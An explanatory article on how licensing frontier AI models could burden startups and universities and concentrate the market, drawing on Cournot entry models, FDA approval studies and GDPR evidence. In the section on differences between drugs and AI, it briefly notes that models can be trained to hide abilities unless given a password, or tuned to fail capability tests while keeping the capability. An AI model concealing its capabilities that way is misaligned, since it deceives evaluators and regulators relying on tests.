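# How licensing AI systems could burden smaller developers and concentrate the market

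## What an AI license is and why it might favor large developers

An AI license is permission from a public authority to do something with an AI system, such as train or release a model, that would be unlawful without it. Governments have long required licenses for activities that are dangerous or hard for the public to judge, such as running a nuclear reactor, selling a vaccine or practicing medicine. From 2023 on, several legislators, researchers and AI companies proposed licensing frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. They feared harms too severe for a court to repair afterwards, so they wanted official review beforehand.

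Critics reply that the burden would fall hardest on startups, universities, nonprofits and open-source groups, which have much less money, staff and computing power than the leading labs. If those developers gave up, established companies would face fewer rivals. There would also be less research on AI risks by people who neither work for a developer nor need its approval to publish. On this view, a licensing law could make the public less safe.

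### How a license differs from other rules

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article from Stanford, compares four instruments that recur in American proposals. Disclosure requires a developer to reveal information, such as how it tested a model. Registration requires a developer to tell the government about a system, but not to wait for approval. An audit, by the developer's own staff or outsiders, checks whether a system performs as its developer claims or meets a standard. Licensing makes an activity illegal until an official permits it, usually after reviewing evidence, and the official can later withdraw that permission.

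European product law uses conformity assessment, a check before sale that a product meets legal requirements. The maker can sometimes do this check itself, in which case no official has to approve the product.

A requirement called registration can be a license in substance. American pesticide makers "register" their products with the Environmental Protection Agency, but the agency weighs costs and benefits before it approves them. Licensing can also be de facto, when companies in effect wait for the government's approval even though no law requires it.

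*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), by a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, identifies three stages that could require a license: assembling the computing hardware, training the model and deploying it. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and its partner OpenAI would need one to train a frontier model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. Smith favors requiring licenses at all three stages, because a license for deployment alone would not address theft of the model during training.

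Other proposals would license the company. A 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required platform companies to get a license if they were "dominant," which depended on their users and sales. Some organizations have suggested licensing practitioners, as states license doctors.

Much of the effect on small developers depends on which activity requires a license. A university group that trains models only to study them would not need a license to sell, but a license requirement for training could stop its work. If data centers need licenses, the requirement falls on the cloud provider, which may pass the cost on to the startups that rent its machines. A license to release works poorly for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run, study or change them, because revoking the license after publication would have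 little effect.

### The Stanford argument and its evidence

The same scholars made the critics' case more briefly a year earlier in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief. At best, they wrote, licensing may be infeasible for some time, because it needs a dedicated agency and clear criteria that would take months or years to establish. At worst, it may harm both safety and competition by "disproportionately burdening less-resourced actors", which would impede useful safety research and concentrate market power in a few well-resourced companies. The brief extends many of these concerns to registration, disclosure and auditing.

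In their 2024 article, Guha and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a good test for a general-purpose model in advance because, unlike a car in a crash test, it has no single use. They also expect small models to keep catching up with large ones. A license based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, would therefore miss some capable systems, and a regulator that lowered the threshold to include them would face many more applicants. The cost of complying could be prohibitive for smaller developers, and onerous requirements could amount to a partial ban. With fewer people able to inspect the technology, faults would stay hidden longer.

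The article's evidence that licensing raises barriers to entry comes from outside AI, chiefly from drug and device approval and from occupational licensing. A 2015 White House report found that occupational licensing reduces employment in the licensed occupations and lowers the wages of unlicensed workers relative to licensed workers with similar experience and education. The article also cites research that links lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher probability that a state will license health care occupations. Guha and colleagues also cite studies of previously unregulated health care trades that found service improved after licensing began, though other work suggests that the gains shrink as requirements tighten.

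The article supports its key claim, that AI licensing may cost smaller developers more than they can bear, by citing a blog post by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a comment submission by the AI Now Institute. Both are advocacy groups, and neither citation provides a measured compliance cost for an AI developer. The claim about concentration is therefore an inference from other industries, and its strength depends on how closely an AI license would resemble a drug approval or a barber's permit.

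Supporters of licensing accept part of this worry. Smith warns that complex or overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a handful of companies, and treats this as a reason to design the license carefully. Zhang (2024) goes further than the Stanford group in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*. Zhang argues that competition among chatbots and other sources of information is itself a remedy for harmful or false chatbot output, so licensing would be unnecessary and could weaken that competition. This argument applies to risks from content and has little bearing on a model that helps someone build a weapon.

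A license could favor large developers in at least five ways, some better supported than others.

### Fixed compliance costs

A fixed compliance cost is the amount a company must spend to meet a rule, regardless of its size or sales. Suppose a license application, including tests, lawyers and security reviews, costs $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that sells $10 billion a year, and 20% for one that sells $10 million.

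Economists have a standard model of how such costs thin out a market, which goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot's work of 1838. Every firm sells the same product at the same unit cost, *c*. The price falls in a straight line as total output *Q* rises: price = *a* − *bQ*. Each firm chooses its output while taking the output of the others as given. With *n* firms, each then earns *M*/(*n* + 1)² before fixed costs, where *M* = (*a* − *c*)²/*b* measures the size of the market. New firms keep entering until this profit only just covers the fixed cost *F*. Setting the two equal gives

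*n* = √(*M*/*F*) − 1.

The university lecture notes *Static Models of Oligopoly* derive the formula this way and show that the Herfindahl index (HHI) for *n* identical firms is 1/*n*. The HHI is usually expressed as the sum of squared market shares in percent, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and *n* equal firms score 10,000/*n*. The table assumes a market of size 3,600, in arbitrary units.

| Fixed cost per firm | Firms that survive | HHI | Gap between price and unit cost (first row = 100) |
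|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11 | 909 | 100 |
| 36 | 9 | 1,111 | 120 |
| 100 | 5 | 2,000 | 200 |

A fourfold rise in the fixed cost removes more than half of the firms and doubles the gap between price and unit cost, but total output falls by only about 9%. The result depends only on the ratio of *M* to *F*. If the market and the fixed cost both quadruple, eleven firms survive as before, so a compliance cost that would drive many firms out of a stagnant market may have little effect in one that grows as fast as AI has.

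The model makes strong assumptions. It treats all firms as identical, so it predicts how many survive but not which ones. The critics' conclusion requires the additional, plausible assumption that firms differ and that those with the fewest sales to spread the cost over leave first. The model also leaves out any benefit from the safety checks.

A smaller number of firms doesn't always mean a loss to society, either. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, showed that markets of this kind tend to attract too many firms. A new firm takes some of its sales from existing firms and counts them as a gain, though society gains nothing from the transfer. In the first row of the table, eleven firms enter, while a planner maximizing total surplus would choose four. Mankiw and Whinston conclude that the government could improve matters here with an entry tax, such as a licensing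 fee.

A fee, however, affects total surplus differently from a compliance cost of the same size. Adding a fee of 11 to the fixed cost of 25 leaves nine firms and raises total surplus, counting the fees that the government collects, from 1,512.5 to 1,557. If each firm instead spends the 11 on paperwork, nine firms still remain, but total surplus falls to 1,458 because the work uses up real resources. Most of the burdens that critics fear from an AI license are compliance costs.

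Mankiw and Whinston's result also weakens, and can reverse, when products differ. A newcomer with an unusual product gives buyers a benefit that it cannot fully capture in its price, so too few firms may enter even without a licensing requirement. This applies at least partly to AI models. A small developer that serves a neglected language or a scientific specialty adds something that another general chatbot would not.

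### Delay

Waiting for a license costs money even when the application is free, and it costs more where prices fall quickly. Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In its main example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model from January 2025, and 0.04 cents with another OpenAI model less than 18 months later. The longer report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

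If prices follow these costs, a capability sells for 13^(−*t*/365) of its original price after *t* days. The price falls by about 19% during a 30-day wait and about 47% during a 90-day wait. A developer that would have sold the same volume every day loses the same shares of the model's lifetime revenue, because the wait removes the days when the price is highest.

The 13-fold estimate is an average, and the range around it is wide. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by researchers at MIT, puts the decline at five- to tenfold a year. At fivefold, a 30-day delay costs a developer about 12% of its model's price, and a 90-day delay about 33%. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest just after a level of performance first appears, at 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold two years later. At those rates, delay hurts the leaders more as a share of price, because a 30-day wait costs the developer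 of a record-setting model about 30% of its price, compared with about 12% for a developer that has matched a two-year-old model.

Waiting for a license may hurt a small company more than a large one, even though the large one loses more money. An incumbent waiting for permission to release one model survives the delay because it can keep selling its older models and other products. A company whose only product is under review has no sales but must still pay salaries and rent computers. If it has enough cash for six months, a 90-day review uses up half of it.

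The calculation also assumes that competitors do not have to wait. Prices fall largely because rivals release cheaper models, and if every developer faced the same review, many of those releases would also be delayed. The full loss falls on a developer that waits while exempt, foreign or already licensed competitors keep selling. Roodman and Bye add that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market, so the percentages are rough estimates.

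### Officials' familiarity with established applicants

Some licenses depend on a checklist, while others, such as American export licenses, depend on an official's judgment of the facts of each case. The more judgment officials use, the more it may help a company to be known to them. An official who has read ten applications from one company knows its staff, its test methods and whether it kept its earlier promises. A newcomer has to establish all of this from scratch, and an official who is short of time may ask it for more evidence or set its application aside.

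Licensing AI seems likely to leave a lot to officials' judgment, because it is hard to write a test for a model without a single purpose. Models also change often, and Guha and colleagues point out that a regulator would have to decide which updates require a new application. Each new application would give a frequent applicant more practice. Smith notes that machine learning expertise is mostly in industry and universities and is scarce in the federal government, so officials might well learn the subject from the companies they see most.

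This argument is based on incentives, and neither Smith nor the Stanford group measures the effect. Familiarity could even work against an incumbent whose earlier models caused trouble. Drug approval is a better place to look for the effect because it has decades of applications from both old and new companies.

### Influence over how the rules are written

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the interests of the companies it regulates. The entry model shows why a large company might want a costly rule. In the market with eleven firms, each firm earns 25 before fixed costs and has a fixed cost of 25, so all of them break even. Suppose a licensing rule raises the fixed cost to 100 for every firm except one incumbent, whose cost stays at 25 because it already complies. Five firms remain, and each earns 100 before fixed costs. The four ordinary firms break even, while the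 incumbent makes a profit of 75.

Licensing can favor large developers even if no one acts in bad faith. A regulator that needs a safety standard quickly will look at what the leading developers already do, and those developers have the staff to answer consultations and propose tests. Their existing practices become the rule, so they can comply at almost no extra cost, while everyone else has to build those practices.

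Economic theory gives this worry some support. In a 1979 paper on minimum quality standards, the economist Hayne Leland found that a profession or industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Guha and colleagues consider licensing particularly susceptible to capture, and cite research on physicians' lobbying as evidence. That research shows that organized insiders push for licenses, but it doesn't show that AI companies would succeed in shaping one.

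### Thresholds that discourage growth

Legislators who want to spare small developers usually add a coverage threshold, a level of compute, spending, revenue or capability above which the rule applies. This exempts companies below the threshold, but those that grow past it take on the full cost at once. Suppose a license costs $5 million a year and applies to companies with revenue above $100 million, and profits before that cost are 20% of revenue. A company with revenue of $100 million makes a profit of $20 million. Just above the threshold, its profit drops to about $15 million, and its revenue has to reach $125 million before its profit is back to $20 million.

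That gap gives a slow-growing company a reason to stop growing, but a company that doubles its revenue every year crosses it in about four months. Successful AI startups are closer to the second case, so a revenue threshold may hold back fewer of them than it would in a mature industry.

A threshold based on compute instead measures the model, regardless of its developer's size. A startup that puts most of its resources into one large training run may need a license when a big company with many small models does not. Developers can also design around a threshold. Nvidia made slower chips to stay below American limits on chip exports to China, and Guha and colleagues suggest that AI developers might adjust their models to fail a capability test while keeping the capability. Nvidia is a large company, and its example shows only that firms respond to thresholds. If regulators kept lowering the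 threshold as small models improved, the license requirement would reach the developers that the threshold was meant to protect.

### A license as evidence of quality

The main theoretical reply to the critics is that a license can help an unknown company sell. This reply starts from the market for lemons, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad and so pay a price that reflects average quality. Makers of the best products find that price too low and leave, which lowers average quality and then the price again. Leland showed that this decline in quality is general, and that a minimum standard, or licensing requirement, raises welfare in a number of cases.

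A hypothetical market shows how. Sellers offer products with qualities spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a product of quality *q* costs *q* to supply. Buyers outnumber sellers and will pay one and a half times the average quality on offer. At any price *p* up to 100, only sellers with quality below *p* stay, so the average quality is *p*/2 and buyers will pay only three quarters of *p*. The price therefore falls until no one sells. If the government forbids sales below quality 20, a price of 60 holds, because the sellers between 20 and 60 stay, their average quality is 40, and buyers will pay 60. Banning the worst products lets all the sellers in that range trade.

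The same example shows how a standard can be set too high. A minimum standard of 34 is enough to bring every seller above it into the market. Raising it to 60 excludes the sellers between 34 and 60, even though buyers wanted what they offered. Each remaining seller then receives 120 instead of about 100, which is why an industry that sets its own standard tends to set a high one.

Applied to AI, the argument suggests that licensing helps newcomers most. A hospital that wants a diagnostic model can trust a famous developer on its reputation, but has no easy way to judge a startup with twelve employees. If both hold the same license, the startup gains more from it. That gain may or may not outweigh the cost and delay of getting the license.

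In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger reexamined Leland's model and agreed that lemons markets are a general phenomenon. But Metzger found that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable, and that the lemons problem alone cannot justify one. According to the blog Healthcare Economist's summary of his 1979 paper, Leland acknowledged that certification would probably do better than licensing even where licensing helps. A certificate gives buyers the same information and leaves them free to buy from a seller without one.

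Certification relies on buyers to pay for the qualities they care about, as a hospital would for an accurate diagnostic model. It does not work for a customer who wants help with a pathogen, who does not care whether the model is safe for everybody else and would prefer an uncertified one. Proposals to license frontier models aim largely at such harms to people other than the buyer. Licensing can ban the sale of unlicensed models, which certification cannot, but a license does less to help a small company win customers when those customers do not value safety.

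## Drug and medical device approval in the United States

Proposals to license AI often use the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. The FDA must approve new drugs and the riskiest medical devices before companies can sell them in the United States. Researchers have decades of records on which companies wait longest for approval and which benefit, so they can measure effects that they can only guess at for AI.

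The system grew out of two disasters. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a similar approval process for AI models, recounts them as a warning. In 1937 a liquid medicine that its maker had never tested for toxicity killed more than 100 Americans. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

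### How a drug or device wins approval

A drug company first studies the toxicity and dosing of a promising compound in the laboratory. It then asks the FDA for permission to test the drug on people, and the agency takes up to 30 days to answer. Three phases of trials usually follow, each lasting from a few months to four years, and together they can take a decade. The company then submits all its results in a new drug application. A team of FDA experts has six to ten months to review it, and the agency can inspect the company's sites and data as part of the review. A refusal is rarely final, because the company can do more work and apply again. After approval, the FDA keeps collecting reports of harm.

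A medical device's route to market depends on its risk and on whether a similar device is already for sale. The maker of a low- or medium-risk device usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. This route, called 510(k), seldom requires a clinical trial, and the FDA aims to answer within 90 days. If no equivalent exists, the maker can use the De Novo route instead. A high-risk device, such as an artificial heart valve, needs premarket approval, which is based on clinical evidence. The FDA's target for that review is 180 days, or 320 if it consults an outside committee.

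Applicants pay for the review. The table shows the rates for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The drug rates are from the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page, and the device rates are from *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, by the professional society RAPS.

| Application | Standard fee | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| New drug, with clinical data | $4,600,753 | Waiver possible for a first application |
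| New drug, without clinical data | $2,300,376 | Waiver possible for a first application |
| High-risk device (premarket approval) | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| New type of device with lower risk (De Novo) | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Device equivalent to an existing one (510(k)) | $28,653 | $7,163 |

The FDA can also waive a drug fee when an applicant's limited resources would make it a significant barrier to innovation, and it generally charges no fee for an application that covers only a rare disease. Makers of generic drugs pay an annual fee based on their size, $1,927,291 for a large company and $192,729 for a small one. These concessions don't cover the cost of the trials.

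### Small drug companies after 1962

The best evidence for the critics' whole argument comes from the period after Congress tightened the drug law. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) grouped American drug companies by research budget and compared their productivity with trends in the United Kingdom. The comparison was meant to separate the FDA's effect from a general slowdown in drug discovery.

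Regulation caused "devastating reductions in research productivity" at smaller American companies. The largest companies had only moderate declines and apparently benefited overall, because their sales gains from weaker competition outweighed their research losses. The critics expect an AI license to affect small and large developers in the same way.

Britain is an imperfect control because it introduced its own drug safety reviews in the 1960s, so the comparison captures only the additional effect of the American rules. It also measures what companies got from their research, but not how many patients the stricter rules protected.

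### The advantage of a familiar applicant

Large drug companies also get approval sooner. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) examines 766 new drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Within 15 months of submission, the FDA had approved more than 40% of the drugs from companies with sales above $13.4 billion, but only 15% of those from small companies. About a quarter of the small companies' drugs never received approval.

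Most earlier studies had looked only at approved drugs. When Carpenter and colleagues added the unapproved ones, the estimated effect of company size on waiting time more than doubled. An increase in a company's sales from a typical $2.1 billion to $5.8 billion was associated with a wait about two months shorter.

The data did not consistently support political influence as an explanation. The researchers tested for it using each company's lobbying budget, its age and whether it was American. The test was rough because the lobbying figures came from 1997 and 1998, even for drugs submitted much earlier.

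A company's history of applications explained more of the difference in waiting times. Having about six more earlier submissions, an increase of one standard deviation, was associated with a wait three months shorter. The expected difference between the least and most experienced applicants was 15 to 18 months. Familiarity alone accounted for 30% to 55% of large companies' advantage.

Carpenter and colleagues' explanation applies even if officials are unbiased and honest. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, a later recall cannot restore its reputation, so officials have a reason to wait for more information. They have less to learn about a company whose work they have seen many times. Up to a point, this familiarity helps even a company whose safety record is slightly worse than average.

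A later result suggests prestige matters as well. *FDA Serves Status*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study of 884 drug applications from 1990 to 2004. Companies in the top 15% for scientific standing waited roughly 200 days less than a company of median standing. The study found that their advantages had less to do with the particular drug's quality.

It is less clear whether better funding for the regulator would remove large companies' advantage. A 1992 law allowed the FDA to charge application fees, which helped it speed up reviews. Carpenter and colleagues found almost the same advantage before and after that year. They also cite a 1999 study in which Mary Olson found that the advantage had disappeared.

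Companies also benefit from being early. Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, examined 1,080 drugs that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and that the FDA later approved. The more drugs already existed for a disease, the longer the next one took to be approved. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's place in the order of entry for its disease was associated with an extra 3.6 months. Patients press harder for a first treatment than for a fifth. Differences between diseases heavily influenced this pattern, but differences between companies did not, so a small company with the first drug for a disease can also benefit.

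### The first device of its kind

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company in a new category of medical device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than the companies that followed. This implies waits of about 28 months for the first company and 21 months for later ones. An earlier version of the study, described in OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015), used 847 premarket approvals in 249 product categories from 1977 to 2007.

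The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. Waits became meaningfully shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that much of the delay came from working out what evidence would be enough. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that Stern contrasts devices with drugs, which are "a relatively homogeneous category of products" with decades of regulation behind them.

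Small companies seem to avoid being first to market with a new type of device. According to Fierce Biotech's *Study: Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage*, Stern found that privately held companies with revenue below $500 million made 14% of follow-on devices but only 7% of first devices. Stern estimated that the delay first entrants face adds $6.7 million to the average $94 million cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. The current small-business discount on the application fee saves $477,549, or about 7% of the cost of that delay.

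The difference between 14% and 7% doesn't prove that the delay keeps small companies out, since they may also lack the money to invent a new kind of high-risk device. Stern says only that the pattern is consistent with higher relative costs for companies short of funds.

Stronger evidence comes from cases where the FDA loosened its rules. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared established device types that the agency had deregulated with others it had not. Deregulation led to more and better new technology, and the increase was largest among smaller companies and those with less regulatory experience. More companies entered the market, and procedures using the devices became cheaper. A Cato Institute brief on an earlier version of the paper, also titled *Regulating the Innovators*, adds that deregulation can make products safer.

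These results support the critics on competition, but they concern devices that doctors had already used for years, so officials had some basis for judging that lighter rules would be safe. Officials would have much less basis for judging that about a frontier model with abilities that no earlier model had.

### Small companies that invent and large companies that sell

Small biotechnology companies are the main counterexample to the idea that approval costs simply drive out small companies. They discover many new drugs despite one of the world's most demanding approval systems, and investors continue to finance them through years without sales.

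The company that discovers a drug is often not the one that sells it. In 1978 Genentech, a two-year-old startup, helped make human insulin in bacteria. It licensed the work to Eli Lilly, a large company that already dominated the American insulin market, and Lilly won FDA approval in 1982. Genentech later sold drugs of its own and grew large, and in 2009 the Swiss company Roche bought the Genentech shares it did not already own.

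In such deals, one company may discover a drug, a second may pay to develop it, and a third may market it, as Carpenter and colleagues note. Their data record the size of the company that submits the application, which is not always the inventor, so a drug from a tiny laboratory can be counted as a large company's product.

The approval system gives a drug's inventor and a more experienced applicant a reason to make a deal. Suppose a drug will sell for $400 million a year, and the experienced applicant can get it approved 15 months sooner than the inventor could. Earlier approval would add $500 million in sales, and the two companies could share the profit. The inventor has less bargaining power because its alternative is a slow application that it may not be able to afford.

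Invention can thus remain spread among many companies while sales concentrate in a few. The approval process is only part of the reason, since large drug companies also have factories and sales staff that startups lack. The studies of approval times do not separate these causes.

AI startups could follow the same path and sell their models, or themselves, to licensed companies. That would preserve some invention, but it would do little for competition among the companies that customers buy from. Requiring a license for training would make this path harder, because a startup would need permission before it had anything to sell. A biotechnology company can discover a compound and show it to buyers before it needs the FDA's permission.

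### How an approval system for AI would work

The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed an FDA for AI before ChatGPT existed, in "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, drew lessons from the FDA in *Safe Before Sale* (2023). *Certified Safe* has a more detailed plan, but most of its procedure comes from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies new aircraft designs.

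The plan would cover any model whose developer intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, a level that no model had reached when the proposal appeared. A new federal agency would control each stage:

1. Before training, the developer applies for permission. It describes the model and its data, predicts what the model will be able to do at several points during training, and shows that its safety measures and data centers are adequate.
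2. During training, officials check the model against those predictions and can order a pause if it becomes much more capable than expected. Meanwhile, the agency and the developer agree on a list of requirements for release and the tests that will show whether the model meets them.
3. After training, the developer runs the tests. The agency gets full access to the model, repeats a sample of the tests and may run its own.
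4. If the model passes, the agency specifies how the developer may use and offer it. Further tests, inspections and reports of harmful incidents continue for as long as the model is in use.

Experienced developers would have two advantages. A board would decide how closely to supervise each project, partly on the basis of "the maturity of the applicant and its level of experience with the process", so newcomers would presumably get closer supervision. Applicants familiar to the FDA gained their advantage without such a rule. The predictions made before training would also be easier for a company that had trained similar models, and a newcomer that guessed too low could have its training run stopped.

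*Certified Safe* warns that the process might be prohibitively burdensome for small or new companies, which might need subsidies. Yet it rates unfair burdens on them as a "shallow" problem, meaning one that almost certainly would not prevent the system from working. It gives a more serious rating, "deep", to the problem of slowing down the American AI industry as a whole.

The low rating makes sense while the threshold is high. In 2024 the most capable models cost more than $100 million to train, so even a fee as high as the one for a new drug would have added less than 5% to that cost. Universities and most startups could not have afforded to train such a model even if no license were required.

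But the threshold may change. In 2021 one of the best language models had 280 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. By late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it. *Certified Safe* rates this erosion of compute thresholds as another deep problem. If a regulator responded by lowering the threshold, the burden on small developers would no longer be shallow.

### Differences between drugs and AI models

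A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but a developer may retrain an AI model many times after release, and other people can make the model more capable by building software around it. Under *Certified Safe*, a developer would notify the agency before retraining a released model to fix a safety problem. The developer might then have to repeat some of the tests, and the model would generally stay in use during them.

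Devices are a closer comparison to AI systems than drugs are, because device makers often improve their products. The FDA charges $95,510 to review a significant change to an approved high-risk device on its 180-day track, or $23,878 for a small business. A small company that made one such change a month would pay about $287,000 a year in fees. For an AI developer that updated its model that often, the fees would matter less than the wait, because it could finish several newer versions before the review of one ended.

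The tests for AI are also much less settled. Aviation rules can require an aircraft to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%, or its emergency lights to stay bright enough for ten minutes. No comparable list exists for a general-purpose model, and *Certified Safe* rates both writing such a list and proving that a model meets it as deep problems. Developers can train a model to hide its abilities unless it receives a password. Daniel Carpenter, who led the studies of drug approval, and Carson Ezell argued in a 2024 paper that AI does not fit "the world of large samples and well-defined risks" in which approval normally works.

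Unsettled tests may be worse for small developers than strict ones. Every early applicant would be like Stern's device pioneers, who lost time while the FDA had no clear guidelines. Officials would also have to use more judgment, which favors applicants they know. Stern also found that published guidelines shortened the wait, which suggests a partial remedy. *Certified Safe* recommends such guidance for common requirements, but a regulator could write it only after someone had worked out which tests to trust.

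AI models lose their value much faster than drugs. A patent can protect a successful drug from copies for years after approval, so its maker loses only part of a long period of high prices to a delay. If the cost of AI falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimated, the price of a given capability would drop by about 72% during a six-month review, 79% during the pioneers' extra 7.2 months alone, and 88% during a ten-month review.

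*Certified Safe* proposes to save time by planning the tests during training and checking results as they arrive. It also argues that the industry's speed encourages honesty, because a developer that will soon need approval for its next model has a strong reason not to deceive the regulator. That reason is weaker for a startup with a single model and an uncertain future, and officials might consider this when deciding whom to trust.

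## European data protection law and New York's virtual currency license

Two rules for digital businesses are closer comparisons for AI than drug and medical device rules in one respect: software companies change their products constantly, while drugs and devices often stay on sale for years. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organizations collect, use and store personal data. It requires no license, but economists have measured its effects on competition in detail. New York's BitLicense is a license for companies that hold or exchange virtual currencies such as bitcoin. Researchers know much less about its effects.

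The EU adopted GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. A company needs a legal ground, such as consent, to use a person's data. It must also secure the data, report breaches, and answer people who want to see, correct or delete their information. The law applies to companies anywhere that serve people in the EU, and fines can reach 4% of global annual revenue. Many of the duties are vague. For example, the law requires "appropriate technical and organizational measures" but leaves each company to work out what is appropriate.

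### Which suppliers websites kept

Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and load videos. Many vendors handle visitors' personal data, so under GDPR each one added to a website's legal risk. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) measured which vendors websites kept. They started from the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, and successfully scanned 27,303 of them. Their software visited the sites 14 times between May and December 2018, appearing as a user in France, and recorded every vendor each site contacted.

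One week after enforcement began, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down from 14.5. Sites tended to keep the largest ones, so the HHI for all vendors rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Among advertising vendors it rose 25%. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Excluding Google and Facebook, the HHI fell 6%.

Google and Facebook lost customers too. The share of sites using Facebook fell from 49.8% to 45.0%, but smaller vendors lost proportionately more. An HHI of 171 is still very low, partly because the calculation treats many different services as one market. Among vendors that measure a site's audience, the HHI was already 4,116 before enforcement and rose to 4,355.

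The study has no control group, because GDPR also changed how many American sites behaved. Its estimates are most convincing for the first week, since three quarters of the drop in vendors came within days of the deadline. The journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports the same main results.

### Compliance costs or known names

Hardly any small vendors left the market, though many should have if compliance costs had caused this concentration. The largest vendor to disappear from sites with mainly European users had been on only 101 of them. By the end of 2018, vendor departures had removed about 2% of the original connections, and new vendors had added about as many. Concentration rose because websites preferred the larger vendors, whether or not the smaller ones could afford to comply.

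Some economists had expected people's consent choices to concentrate the market, because people might consent more readily to a company they had heard of. Johnson and colleagues found little sign of this, since the HHI rose by 25 points both on sites with a standard consent tool and on sites without one.

Websites may have kept Google and Facebook because their services were better or because a famous vendor seemed legally safer, and the data don't show which. The HHI rose 19% among vendors that probably handled personal data and only 6% among the rest, so the law clearly influenced the choice. But sites kept Google and Facebook even though neither had joined the industry's shared system for passing on users' consent, which made them less convenient to use lawfully. FDA officials were quicker to approve companies they knew, and websites under GDPR may have had a similar preference for familiar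 companies without any official telling them to.

Kollnig and colleagues (2021), in *Before and after GDPR*, did not find the pattern among companies that track people inside mobile apps. The HHI rose from 1,120 in 2017 to 1,150 in 2020 on a 10,000-point scale. When they gave popular apps more weight, it fell from 710 to 670.

GDPR also created business for newcomers. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) tracked the companies that supply consent tools on 11,819 websites in countries with GDPR or similar rules. The number of active suppliers rose from fewer than 20 before the law to 35 by the end of 2019. The early leader, Iubenda, had served more than 40% of the sites that used such a tool, but new competitors quickly eroded its lead. An AI license could create a similar market for companies that test models or prepare applications.

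### Apps that disappeared or never appeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. It concluded that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store and cut the entry of new ones by 47%.

The apps that were never launched may matter more than the ones that left. Developers know how popular their existing apps are, so a costly rule mostly removes apps with few users. But nobody knows in advance which new apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as entry overall, which suggests that GDPR prevented successes as well as failures. Using a model of consumer demand, Janßen and colleagues estimated that lower entry would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32%. That estimate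 leaves out any value people place on better privacy. Apps became less intrusive after GDPR, although this partly continued an earlier trend.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) disputed the finding that GDPR caused the departures. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time, and the number of apps in its store began to drop well before enforcement started. Apple's store, which already removed old apps regularly, had no comparable drop.

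This criticism seriously weakens the claim about departures, but it weakens the claim about new apps less. Janßen and colleagues found that entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, which a cleanup by Google cannot explain. They also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the effect.

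The study is still a working paper. Joel Waldfogel, one of its authors, calls it an old version on the web page *Recent publications* and says a major revision is coming. The study doesn't measure whether large developers gained market share. Average use per app rose among apps launched after GDPR, as one would expect if higher costs left room for fewer products.

### The cost of data

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, working paper, 2024, revised 2026) uses data on companies' cloud computing to estimate the cost of GDPR. It compares European companies with similar American ones, using seven years of records from a global cloud provider. Two years after the law took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data than the American ones and used 15% less computing.

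They then used a model of production to estimate how large an increase in the cost of data would explain these changes. The increase was 22% on average and 28% for software companies. It was smaller for companies with more employees, which supports the critics' claim that regulation costs small companies relatively more.

The effect on total costs was much smaller, because data accounts for a small part of what most companies spend. Production costs rose by 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing. Increases of that size would rarely drive a healthy company out of business. But the estimate excludes fixed costs, multinational companies and any loss of innovation.

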